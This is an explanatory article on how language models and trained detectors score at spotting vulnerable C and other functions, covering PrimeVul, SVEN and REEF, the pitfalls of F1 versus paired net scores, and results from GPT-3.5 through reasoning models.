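# Vulnerability detection scores across language model generations, from GPT-3.5 to reasoning models

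## What function-level detection asks and how it is scored

Function-level vulnerability detection is the task of deciding, from the source text of one function, whether that function contains a security flaw. A function is a named block of code that other parts of a program call to do a particular job. Most academic work on finding flaws with machine learning takes this form. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading software engineering and security venues from January 2020 to December 2024 and found that 88% treated the problem as a yes-or-no question about a single function.

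For several years, researchers addressed that question with small models trained on functions labelled vulnerable or safe. In 2023 they began testing general-purpose language models as well, starting with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they have since reported scores for later generations. It is hard to tell from these scores whether the newer general models have caught up with the small, specially trained ones, because papers report different measures, and a model can lead on one measure while performing at chance on another.

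### One function and its fix

The C function below copies a label into a buffer, a block of memory with room for 64 characters, and then stores it.

```c
void save_label(struct record *r, const char *src, size_t len)
{
    char buf[64];

    memcpy(buf, src, len);
    store_label(r, buf, len);
}
```

Nothing here compares `len`, the length of the incoming text, with the size of the buffer. If a caller passes 200 characters, `memcpy` writes 136 of them past the buffer's end, over whatever the program keeps there. Security people call this an out-of-bounds write. A crash is the milder result. In some cases, according to MITRE's *CWE-787*, the entry for this error in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, an attacker can overwrite a return address, which determines where the program continues, and so run code that the program's authors never intended. The fix is a bounds check:

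```c
void save_label(struct record *r, const char *src, size_t len)
{
    char buf[64];

    if (len > sizeof(buf))
        return;
    memcpy(buf, src, len);
    store_label(r, buf, len);
}
```

A detector receives one of these versions at a time. It should flag the first listing as vulnerable and clear the repaired one as safe.

Dataset builders usually take the labels from a project's history. They find a commit (a recorded change to the code) that repaired a known flaw, then label the function's earlier version vulnerable and the repaired version safe. They generally label functions the commit didn't change as safe too. The label therefore reflects what happened in the whole program, but the detector is given only the function. For example, nothing in `save_label` shows whether any caller passes more than 64 characters.

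### Trained detectors, prompted models and reasoning models

A trained detector starts as a language model already trained on a large body of code. Its builders add a small output layer that produces a single score, then fine-tune the model by adjusting all its weights on functions with known labels. Users can choose the score above which a function counts as vulnerable. The usual starting points are CodeBERT (2020), CodeT5 (2021) and UniXcoder (2022), which are tiny by current standards. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) used a CodeT5 with 60 million parameters, versions of CodeBERT and UniXcoder with 125 million each, and two trained detectors with 7 billion each.

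A prompted model has had no further training on the task. It gets the function and an instruction, and it answers in text. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) gave every model the same, typical prompt, which asks for a verdict of "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" on the first line and then a brief justification. Ding and colleagues tried two other styles on GPT-4. One put two solved examples before the question, and the other, chain-of-thought prompting, told the model to work through steps before answering. In each case the user gets only a verdict, with no cut-off to adjust.

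Reasoning models, such as o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are prompted the same way, but their developers have trained them to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, even when the prompt doesn't request one. The categories overlap slightly. *Boosting Vulnerability Detection of LLMs via Curriculum Preference Optimization* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents ReVD, a detector built by training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on written explanations of flaws and their fixes. ReVD explains its verdicts in prose, but it is a trained detector because its weights have been adjusted on labelled functions.

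The general models in the comparisons run roughly as follows:

- 2022: GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT
- 2023: GPT-4
- 2024: GPT-4o, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model
- 2025: DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5
- 2026: the panel for which Cichoń and Dmitruk published results in September, with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3 among its members

### Precision, recall and the base rate

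Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector flags. Precision is the share of its flags that land on functions that really are vulnerable. F1 combines them as a harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which stays low if either one is low. It is the number that papers in this field quote most readily, often next to plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right.

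Precision and F1 both depend heavily on the base rate, the share of functions in the test set that are vulnerable. A detector that flags 60 of 100 vulnerable functions and 40 of 100 safe ones has a recall, precision and F1 of 60%. PrimeVul, the dataset of C and C++ functions that Ding and colleagues released in 2024, has about 3,200 safe functions for every 100 vulnerable ones. At that ratio, the same detector would still find 60 of the 100 vulnerable functions, but it would also raise 1,280 false alarms by flagging 40% of the safe ones. Its precision would drop to 4.5% and its F1 to 8.3%.

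Accuracy has the opposite problem, because it can reward labeling every function safe. PrimeVul's full test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones, so a program that labels them all safe scores 97.3%. The CodeBERT detector that Ding and colleagues trained on PrimeVul scored slightly lower, at 96.87%.

Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy on vulnerable functions and the accuracy on safe ones, so chance is 50% at any base rate. The detector in the example above has a balanced accuracy of 60% on both sets.

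These measures give little indication of whether a tool would be bearable in daily use, where nearly all code is safe and someone has to check each false alarm. Ding and colleagues proposed the Vulnerability Detection Score, or VD-S, to address this. It is the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when its cut-off is raised until it flags at most 0.5% of the safe ones. On PrimeVul's test set, 0.5% is about 126 false alarms. Lower scores are better, and a detector that scored functions at random would miss 99.5% of the vulnerable ones. A detector with a good F1 can still have a poor VD-S. On BigVul, an older dataset, CodeBERT had an F1 of 62.88% but a VD-S of 81.77%, which means it missed more than four in five vulnerable functions. VD-S requires an adjustable cut-off, and Ding and colleagues report it for the trained detectors but not for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so it can't be used to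 compare the two groups.

### Pairs

The two versions of `save_label` form a pair, which consists of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. Ding and colleagues built a test from pairs whose versions share at least 80% of their text. They reasoned that a model relying on surface patterns would treat both versions alike, and that only testing on pairs would reveal this. Each pair has four possible outcomes.

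| Outcome | Vulnerable version | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Pair-correct (P-C) | flagged | cleared |
| Both-flagged (P-V) | flagged | flagged |
| Both-cleared (P-B) | cleared | cleared |
| Reversed (P-R) | cleared | flagged |

Most paired studies use the pair-correct rate as their main score. Some give a count, such as the 122 correct pairs out of 435 (28.0%) in *AEGIS* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

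Pair-correct alone has a gap in it, though. A detector that answers at random will get some pairs right by luck, and by the same luck it will get about as many exactly backwards. Subtracting the reversed rate removes that contribution. Wen and colleagues introduced the difference in 2025 as the "Vulnerability Pair-Score", on the grounds that F1 may favour models that say "vulnerable" more often; Cichoń and Dmitruk call the same quantity the net score:

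net score = P-C − P-R.

### A detector with no skill

How much of each measure can a detector earn without reading the code? Imagine one that flags every function with the same probability *p*, whichever version it has in front of it, and decides each case independently. It flags both versions of a pair with probability *p* × *p*. It clears both with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). To get the pair right it must flag the vulnerable version and clear the fixed one, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and to reverse the pair it must clear the vulnerable version and flag the fixed one, which has the same probability. So

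P-V = *p*², P-B = (1 − *p*)², P-C = P-R = *p*(1 − *p*),

and the net score is zero for every *p*.

F1 behaves differently. On a balanced set, half of whatever this detector flags is vulnerable, so its precision is 1/2. Its recall is *p*. Putting these into the formula for F1 gives

F1 = 2 × ½ × *p* / (½ + *p*) = 2*p* / (1 + 2*p*),

which climbs steadily as *p* rises. Cichoń and Dmitruk use this detector as their reference point, and a few values show why.

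| Flag probability *p* | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |

Moving from *p* = 0.1 to *p* = 0.9 nearly quadruples F1, although the detector is no better at telling vulnerable code from safe code and gets the same 9% of pairs right. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) contains a general theorem that a classifier that gives every example the same score maximises its expected F1 by predicting "positive" for all of them. Cichoń and Dmitruk point to an example in the results table of Vul-RAG, a detection system from 2024, where answering "vulnerable" every time gets the highest F1, 0.67, but no pairs right.

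The table also shows that pair-correct depends on the flag rate, the share of all functions that a model calls vulnerable. Flipping a coin (*p* = 0.5) gets a quarter of all pairs right, while flagging every function gets none right, although neither method uses any information about the code. Real models tend towards the second case because they often give the same answer to two functions whose text is at least 80% identical, and a pair that gets the same answer twice cannot be right. A pair-correct rate below 25% therefore does not establish that a model is worse than guessing, and the net score is needed to determine that.

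In a finite test, a detector with no skill can score above or below zero by chance. Ding and colleagues ran a random guesser that got 22.70% of pairs correct and 24.65% reversed, for a net score of −1.95 points, although the expected score is zero. Each pair contributes +1, −1 or 0. If a no-skill detector flags each function with probability *p*, the variance of one contribution is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the standard error of the net score over *n* pairs is the square root of 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. On 435 pairs, a common size for PrimeVul's paired test, a coin has a standard error of 3.4 points, and its net score will fall within about 6.6 points of zero in 19 runs out of 20. For a no-skill detector that flags 90% of functions, that range narrows to about 4 points either side of zero, and many published differences between models are smaller than this.

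### Putting paired studies on one scale

Studies that report accuracy on pairs and studies that report pair outcomes turn out to be measuring the same thing. The detector flags the vulnerable version in the pair-correct and both-flagged cases, so its flag rate on vulnerable functions is P-C + P-V. It flags the fixed version in the both-flagged and reversed cases, so its flag rate on fixed functions is P-V + P-R. Subtract one from the other and P-V drops out:

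flag rate on vulnerable − flag rate on fixed = P-C − P-R = net score.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the flag rate on vulnerable functions and one minus the flag rate on fixed ones, hence

balanced accuracy = (1 + net score) / 2.

This identity holds for any detector on any set of pairs, however correlated its two answers are, as long as every function gets a verdict. If a model runs out of space or breaks the required format, the identity applies only to the pairs where it gave both verdicts.

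Balanced accuracy on pairs is also how often, on average, someone could identify the vulnerable version from the detector's two verdicts. They would pick the flagged version when the verdicts differ and guess at random when they agree. They would be right in all pair-correct cases and, on average, half of the ties, which gives the same (1 + net score)/2.

The results that Wen and colleagues report on PrimeVul's pairs confirm the arithmetic. The share of vulnerable functions that a model flags can also be calculated from its F1 and net score, both written as fractions, as F1 × (1 − net) / (2 × (1 − F1)). For GPT-4 that is 0.434 × 0.9656 / 1.132, or 0.370, which is 161 of 435 functions. The counts below come from this formula, and the other columns are the published percentages.

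| Detector | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | F1 | Net score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, trained | 42 | 33 | 16.47 | 2.07 | 51.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 277 | 279 | 55.90 | −0.46 | 49.77 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 161 | 146 | 43.40 | 3.44 | 51.72 |
| ReVD (7B), trained | 322 | 252 | 63.83 | 16.09 | 58.05 |

Llama, an open model from Meta, beats GPT-4 by more than 12 points of F1, but it flags nearly two thirds of all functions, and flags the repaired ones slightly more often than the vulnerable ones. The no-skill formula with *p* = 0.64 gives an F1 of 0.56, the same as Llama's. CodeBERT is far behind GPT-4 on F1 but less than a point behind on accuracy, because most of the F1 gap comes from how rarely CodeBERT flags anything. ReVD is the only one of the four whose net score is clearly more than noise.

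Balanced accuracy works less well as a common scale when a test set's safe functions are not repaired versions of the vulnerable ones, because the detector faces an easier contrast. It may separate a risky-looking function from an unrelated harmless one by length, subject or source project, without detecting the flaw. CodeBERT's results from Ding and colleagues indicate roughly how large the effect is. Its accuracy and F1 on the full PrimeVul test set imply that it flagged about 15% of vulnerable functions and 0.9% of safe ones, a balanced accuracy of roughly 57%. On the pairs, it flagged 13.1% of vulnerable functions and 12.1% of fixed ones, a balanced accuracy of 50.5%. The same model scores nearly seven points lower when the safe functions are fixed versions of the vulnerable ones, so a score from an unpaired set is only roughly comparable with one from pairs and probably overstates the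 detector's ability.

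## GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against trained detectors in 2024

In early 2024, the best of the trained detectors had an F1 of nearly 70% on the popular BigVul dataset. Ding and colleagues suspected that the older datasets were too easy, and in March they released a stricter one, PrimeVul. They retrained the detectors on it and ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on its pairs, so the two kinds of model can be compared on the same functions.

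### Building PrimeVul

They first merged four collections of security fixes: BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul. To remove duplicates, they stripped out spaces, tabs and line breaks, computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of the remaining text, and kept one function per hash. A detector can classify a test function correctly from memory if the training set contains a copy. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test set were exact copies of functions in the training set, as were 18.9% in CVEfixes.

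The older datasets also had less accurate labels. They marked every function changed by a flaw-repairing commit as vulnerable, but such commits often change other functions too, for instance to pass along a new parameter. PrimeVul labels a function as vulnerable only if it meets at least one of two narrower rules. Under the first, it must be the only function the commit changed. Under the second, the flaw's entry in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue, must mention the function by name, or mention its file when the commit changed no other function in that file. In manual checks, PrimeVul's labels were far more accurate than BigVul's.

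This left 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 safe functions from 755 projects. Ding and colleagues sorted them by commit date and used the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, keeping functions from the same commit together. Earlier datasets were split at random, so a detector could train on the repaired version of a function and then be tested on the vulnerable original.

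PrimeVul's test set has 564 pairs. Many later papers report 435, probably because they use a smaller release from September 2024. According to the project's code repository, DLVulDet's *PrimeVul* (2024), that release contains only the vulnerabilities for which the team could recover details such as the commit message and the file.

### What happened to the trained detectors

StarCoder2, an open code model with 7 billion parameters, had the highest F1 of the detectors on BigVul. Ding and colleagues trained one copy on BigVul and another on PrimeVul. The table gives the results in percent, with net scores calculated from the published pair outcomes. The fourth column is 100 minus the VD-S, which is the share of vulnerable functions the detector finds at the strict cut-off.

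| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Found at 0.5% false alarms | Net score on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.26 | 30.86 | 33.05 |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.09 | 3.17 | 0.36 |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.05 | 10.36 | 1.06 |

Some of the drop in F1 comes from PrimeVul's lower base rate. But the base rate doesn't affect the figure in the fourth column, which fell from 31% to 3%. Training on PrimeVul recovered about a quarter of that loss.

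On BigVul, StarCoder2 seemed good at telling a flawed function from its repaired version, with a net score of 33 points on such pairs. On PrimeVul, its net score was 1, even after training on that dataset. The other four trained detectors' scores also fell, from between 21 and 37 points on BigVul to between −0.2 and 1.1 on PrimeVul.

Ding and colleagues changed the labels, the handling of duplicates and the data split together, so their results don't show how much each change contributed. Exact copies are unlikely to be the only cause, because they made up 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions, while StarCoder2 found 31% of those functions at the strict cut-off.

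They also tried two ways of training better detectors, both on UniXcoder. One weighted mistakes on vulnerable functions up to 40 times as heavily as mistakes on safe ones. That raised F1 a little, but most of the extra flags fell on both versions of a pair, and the share of pairs with both versions flagged rose from 12% to between 18% and 26%. At the strict cut-off, the detector still missed about 90% of vulnerable functions.

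The other method, contrastive learning, pushes the model's internal representations of vulnerable and safe functions apart. Its better variant got 13 pairs right and reversed only 2, for a net score of 1.95 points, the best of any trained detector in the study. It would be risky to conclude much from that score, because it rests on so few pairs and several variants were tried.

The trained detectors had learned something. On the full PrimeVul test set, CodeBERT caught 78 of 695 vulnerable functions at its strict cut-off, with at most 126 false alarms. Random scores would have caught three or four. Some of this advantage may come from recognising risky-looking code in general, which doesn't help to distinguish the two versions of a pair when both look risky.

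### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the pairs

To save money, Ding and colleagues ran the OpenAI models only on the pairs. The versions were gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and gpt-4-0125-preview, according to DLVulDet. Both models got the two-example prompt, which allowed only a yes or no reply, and the chain-of-thought prompt. They also tested a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5.

The pair outcomes below are the published percentages, and the net scores follow from them.

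| Detector | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, trained | 1.06 | 12.94 | 84.75 | 1.24 | −0.18 |
| CodeBERT, trained | 1.77 | 11.35 | 86.17 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| UniXcoder, trained | 1.60 | 12.06 | 85.11 | 1.24 | 0.36 |
| StarCoder2, trained | 2.30 | 8.16 | 88.30 | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| CodeGen2.5, trained | 3.01 | 10.82 | 84.22 | 1.95 | 1.06 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 1.24 | 5.32 | 90.96 | 2.48 | −1.24 |
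| GPT-3.5, two examples | 5.67 | 13.83 | 77.84 | 2.66 | 3.01 |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 6.21 | 4.79 | 83.51 | 5.50 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4, two examples | 5.14 | 71.63 | 21.45 | 1.77 | 3.37 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 12.94 | 54.26 | 24.47 | 8.33 | 4.61 |
| Random guessing | 22.70 | 26.24 | 26.42 | 24.65 | −1.95 |

In 2024, GPT-4 with chain of thought, a general model with no training on the task, got about four times as many pairs right as the best trained detector in the table. It also had the highest net score.

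The result is usually remembered differently because the bottom row has a much higher pair-correct rate than GPT-4. Ding and colleagues concluded from it that the GPT models' performance was "actually no better than a random guess".

Coin flipping is a misleading baseline here because it gives the two versions of a pair different verdicts about half the time. GPT-4 with chain of thought did so for only 120 of the 564 pairs. Even if it had been right on all 120, it would have scored 21.3%, which is lower than the coin-flip score.

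A fairer test is how often GPT-4 was right on the pairs it did split. It got 73 of them right and 47 backwards, a gap that a detector with no skill would produce about 2% of the time. With two examples, GPT-4 split far fewer pairs but was right more often, getting 29 right and 10 backwards. Neither result looks like luck. None of the five trained detectors passes the same test. CodeBERT, for example, got 10 right and 4 backwards, which could easily happen by chance.

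GPT-4 still did only slightly better than chance. Its net score of 4.61 is equivalent to a balanced accuracy of 52.3%, which is too low to check whether a repair had worked. Ding and colleagues were right that GPT-4 was not ready for practical use, although "random" understates its performance.

### How big was the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4?

GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 depends on the prompt. With chain of thought, the net score rose from 0.7 to 4.6 points. With two examples, it rose from 3.0 to 3.4, a difference of two pairs. Even the larger gain could be noise, since it is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two models' mistakes are independent.

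The results look very different when measured by F1, which Ding and colleagues don't report for the GPT models but which can be calculated from the pair outcomes. With two examples, GPT-3.5 had an F1 of 29% and GPT-4 had 61%. Nearly all of that improvement came from GPT-4 flagging functions as vulnerable more often. Under the same instructions, it flagged 75% of all functions and GPT-3.5 flagged 18%.

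GPT-4's margin over the trained detectors is also less certain than it looks from the pair-correct column. GPT-4 with chain of thought labeled 26 more pairs correctly than backwards, while three trained detectors each labeled 6 more. That 20-pair difference is also roughly 1.6 standard errors. Both GPT-4 prompts came out ahead of all five trained detectors in the table, so GPT-4 probably had a small lead, but 564 pairs are too few to be sure of its size.

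The comparison also calls for caution because the training commands in DLVulDet's repository cut each function off after 512 tokens (word fragments), perhaps fifty lines of C. If the repair comes after that point, the detector receives the same text for the vulnerable and repaired versions and cannot classify both correctly. The prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could hold much longer functions.

The split by date kept the newest functions out of the detectors' fine-tuning data, but Ding and colleagues had no control over what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. That training data may have included some of these projects, along with their fixes. If it did, the comparison overstates GPT-4's ability relative to the detectors.

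GPT-4's 2024 lead over the trained detectors was shown only on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The study did not include a run of GPT-4 on the full test set, where the trained detectors performed best. GPT-4 flagged between 63% and 73% of the repaired functions as vulnerable, depending on the prompt. It might well have flagged ordinary safe code less often, but the full set has 25,216 safe functions. Flagging a tenth of them would mean about 2,500 false alarms, while the trained detectors' strict cut-off allows 126.

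Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 might have settled whether a large model with task training beats both groups, but its training was limited. For cost reasons, Ding and colleagues gave it a single pass over all the vulnerable training functions and three times as many safe ones, drawn at random from almost 179,000. A sample that size includes fewer than one in ten of the repaired versions, so the model had little chance to learn what a repair looks like. It labeled both versions safe in 91% of pairs, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the 1:3 ratio of vulnerable to safe functions in its training data. The result is weak evidence of how the model would have performed with a better training set.

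### Fourteen models on SVEN

*A Comprehensive Study of the Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Steenhoek, Alam and colleagues, 2024) got a similar result from different data. It tested general and code-oriented models on SVEN, a small dataset whose builders had checked every security fix by hand. The first version of the paper covered 11 models and 100 functions. A revision covered 14 models and 772 functions, or 386 pairs, with five kinds of flaw: reading out of bounds, writing out of bounds, integer overflow, using memory after freeing it, and following a null pointer (one that points to nothing).

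The researchers tried several kinds of prompt. Some only asked whether the function was buggy. Others added a list of flaw types or six solved examples, sometimes chosen for their similarity to the function in question and sometimes arranged as vulnerable and fixed pairs. Others included worked explanations, taken from published vulnerability descriptions or from the output of Infer, a program that analyses code without running it. No prompt was best for every model, so they reported each model's score with its best prompt. This slightly inflates the scores, because a prompt chosen for its results on the test functions may have done well there partly by luck.

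Even so, the highest balanced accuracy was 54.5%. The table lists the two OpenAI models' PrimeVul results beside their scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The HumanEval score is the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt.

| Model | HumanEval | SVEN balanced accuracy | SVEN net score | PrimeVul net score, two examples | PrimeVul net score, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
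| GPT-3.5 | 64.9 | 51.8 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 | 87.1 | 52.9 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

GPT-4 was 22 points better than GPT-3.5 at writing short programs but about 1 point better at spotting vulnerable ones. Steenhoek and colleagues used the "turbo" versions of both models, which may differ from those Ding and colleagues ran, and the two studies used different prompts. Even so, all four GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 results with examples or tailored prompts fall between 3 and 5.2 points.

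The net scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on SVEN differ by 1.7 points, which is again too small to mean much. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 gave split verdicts on 28% of pairs and GPT-3.5 on 20%. At about those rates, the standard error of a net score on 386 pairs is around 2.5 points.

GPT-4 did outperform GPT-3.5 on easier material, scoring 65.8% against 56.1% on simple textbook flaws from the CWE catalogue. DeepSeek-Coder, a much smaller open model, scored slightly higher than both. One of these examples adds three months of sales figures in a variable too small to hold the total, and a few lines of code contain everything needed to see the problem.

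The results were reversed for finding a bug's exact location. The first version of the study included 27 bugs in two standard Unix tools, with a bug report, a failing test and the relevant source files. GPT-3.5 located four of the bugs and GPT-4 located none. Twelve professional engineers had worked on the same bugs in an earlier experiment, and every bug was located by at least one of them.

### Trouble with bounds checks

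To understand why models that write decent code are so poor at detecting vulnerabilities, Steenhoek and colleagues studied the models' explanations. For the first version of their paper, three of them read 287 responses in which a model had called a function vulnerable and given its reasons. They found at least one error in 57% of the responses.

Errors about bounds checks and null checks were much more common than other kinds. Of the 159 responses that involved such a check, 76 (48%) got it wrong, compared with error rates of 8% for integer arithmetic and 6% for pointer operations. In one case, StarChat-β warned that a function used a pointer without checking for null, although the function had done so a few lines earlier. In the revision, about half of the explanations that involved such checks again contained errors.

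This matters for pairs because the whole flaw is often a missing check. The repair to `save_label` was a single `if` statement. A model that overlooks or misjudges that statement will flag the repaired version for the same reason as the original. GPT-4 flagged both versions of more than half of the PrimeVul pairs, which fits this explanation.

It fits only loosely, though, because most of the responses came from smaller open models. In the first version, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini each produced fewer than five usable explanations. They may have failed for different reasons.

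Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*. They trained a simple classifier only on code metrics, which are standard measurements of a program's size and complexity, and it did as well as leading language models. When they changed the value of a metric, the language models' answers tended to shift with it. A small repair barely changes a function's length or complexity, so a model that relies on them will usually give the same answer before and after the repair.

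### Would larger models have helped?

Steenhoek and colleagues concluded that scaling alone, meaning bigger models and more training data, probably wouldn't solve the problem. Across the ten open models they compared, the number of parameters accounted for only 2% of the variation in score (R² = 0.02). More training data didn't improve scores significantly either. StarCoder2, for example, was trained on much more code than its predecessor StarCoder but beat it on only one of the five kinds of flaw. Fine-tuning also gave no significant gain.

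The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The open models in the study had between 1.3 and 45 billion parameters, and all of them scored close to chance. Most of the variation in their scores is therefore noise, so size can't explain much of it. Scores would show the same flat trend if skill only began to appear in models well above that range.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might have filled the gap, but they are only two models, they differ in training as well as scale, and OpenAI had not disclosed their sizes. One would have to beat the other by about 7 points of net score on SVEN, or nearly 5 on PrimeVul with chain of thought, for the difference to stand out clearly from noise. Either study would probably have missed a steady gain of 3 points per generation, even though such gains would add up to a substantial total after several generations.

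The two 2024 studies suggest that GPT-4 was at most slightly better than GPT-3.5 at detecting vulnerabilities, though neither could measure the difference well.

Later work partly supports the pessimists. Li and Zhong (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, found that larger models performed better, as did models given more computation when answering, but with diminishing returns and trade-offs in recall. They also gave the models more of the surrounding program, so their result doesn't carry over directly to single functions. On PrimeVul itself, GPT-4 got 12.94% of pairs correct, within the 7% to 18% range that Cichoń and Dmitruk recorded for seven models in 2026.

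In their revised paper, Steenhoek and colleagues point to reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as another kind of scaling, which neither 2024 study had tried. All 14 models tested on SVEN were non-reasoning models, with answers capped at 512 tokens.

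## DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini compared with models that do not reason at length

Several 2025 comparisons include the reasoning models missing from both 2024 studies, and each gave every model the same code and prompt. Long reasoning helped a little on real functions and usually much more on short programs written for testing.

### One prompt, seven languages

Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these comparisons on real code in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*. They took functions from REEF, a collection of security fixes from 2016 to 2023 in C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python. If a fix changed a function, they labelled the old version vulnerable and the new one safe. They dropped functions longer than 512 tokens because many small detectors can't read more than that. They split the remaining 20,165 functions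 at random within each language, using 80% for training and about 10%, or 2,026 functions, for testing.

The prompt required each model to return only a 1 for a vulnerable function or a 0 for a safe one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had to answer immediately, while DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-plus, a reasoning model from Alibaba, could work through the code first.

Shu and colleagues also trained several small detectors, and the best was CodeT5P, a successor to CodeT5. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same training functions and tested it with and without three solved examples in the prompt. The figures below are percentages, except the net scores, which are in points.

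| Model | Accuracy | Vulnerable flagged | Fixed flagged | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 48.3 | 61.8 | 65.4 | −3.6 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 49.9 | 36.3 | 36.4 | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 52.2 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 4.2 |
| QwQ-plus, prompted | 53.5 | 48.4 | 41.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58.7 | 46.2 | 28.6 | 17.6 |
| CodeT5P, trained | 60.4 | 95.3 | 75.0 | 20.3 |
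| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, with examples | 72.0 | 67.2 | 23.2 | 44.0 |

The safe functions are repaired versions of vulnerable ones, so the net score (the difference between the two flag rates) is comparable with those of the paired studies, although the test set may not contain both versions of each function. For prompted GPT-4o, the paper reports a false alarm rate of 26.3%, which conflicts with the accuracy and precision it reports. The table uses 36.4%, the rate implied by those two figures.

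GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did no better than chance. The standard error of a net score on this test set is about 2.2 points, so DeepSeek-R1's score is almost two standard errors above zero and QwQ-plus's is more than three. QwQ-plus classified 73 more functions correctly than GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 classified 47 more. DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o could still be noise, but QwQ-plus's lead is less likely to be.

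Size alone made less difference. Llama 3 scored 50% with 8 billion parameters and also with 70 billion.

F1 exaggerates the gain from reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 58%, compared with 42% for GPT-4o, but it flagged 64% of all functions as vulnerable, while GPT-4o flagged 36%. A detector that flagged functions at random would have an F1 of 56% at DeepSeek-R1's flag rate and 42% at GPT-4o's.

The prompt should have favoured the reasoning models, since it stopped the others from writing even a short analysis, so a gain of 4 to 7 points is modest. It is roughly in line with the net scores of 2 to 14 points that Cichoń and Dmitruk recorded for DeepSeek-R1 on six sets of pairs in 2026. Reasoning didn't help the models find the faulty lines in a function already known to be vulnerable. On that task, DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 27%, QwQ-plus 31% and GPT-4o 33%.

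These models differ in size and training data as well as in reasoning, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the gain. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) tested this more cleanly by comparing a model trained with and without reasoning. It also found an advantage for reasoning, especially on types of flaw outside the training data.

CodeT5P scored well above both reasoning models, although it flagged three quarters of the repaired functions. It reached 71% accuracy on JavaScript but only 51% on C, which is consistent with the near-chance results of trained detectors on PrimeVul's pairs. The random split may also have helped it by putting code from the same projects in both the training and test sets.

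After both models were fine-tuned on the same functions, GPT-4o, prompted without examples, came within two points of the accuracy of CodeT5P, a much smaller model. That gap is small enough to be noise, so GPT-4o had no clear advantage. Shu and colleagues put the cost of tuning GPT-4o at $86 and of training a small detector at under $6.

### Did the examples give away the answers?

Adding three solved examples to the prompt contributed 13 points of the general model's 72%, so its win is less decisive than it looks. The same kind of prompt made most untuned models worse. GPT-3.5 fell from 48% to 36%, DeepSeek-Coder from 50% to 39% and the smaller Llama 3 from 50% to 43%. On 2,026 functions, 36% is about twelve standard errors below chance. If the examples had only made GPT-3.5's answers random, it would have scored around 50%, so something in the prompt must have steered it towards the wrong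 answer.

Shu and colleagues chose the examples by searching the training set with BM25, a formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Nearly every function in the dataset has a twin, the version from before or after the fix, which is almost identical but has the opposite label. The paper describes a random split within each language and no step to keep twins together, so the search could have returned a test function's twin as an example. The paper also describes a filter for exact matches, but twins would pass through it because the fix makes them differ.

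If the split did not keep twins together, about 80% of the test functions had their twin in the training set, and BM25 would rank that twin at or near the top. The prompt would then contain almost the same function with the opposite label. GPT-3.5 would score 36% if it copied that label for about a third of these functions and guessed on the rest.

A model that had learned to look for small differences could use the labelled twin to classify the test function. Suppose the test function is the vulnerable `save_label` and the prompt includes the repaired version, marked safe. The missing bounds check is then easy to spot, and the label shows which version is vulnerable. Someone scanning new code for unknown flaws wouldn't have a labelled twin to compare it with.

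This is a hypothesis, because the paper doesn't report how often a twin appeared among the examples.

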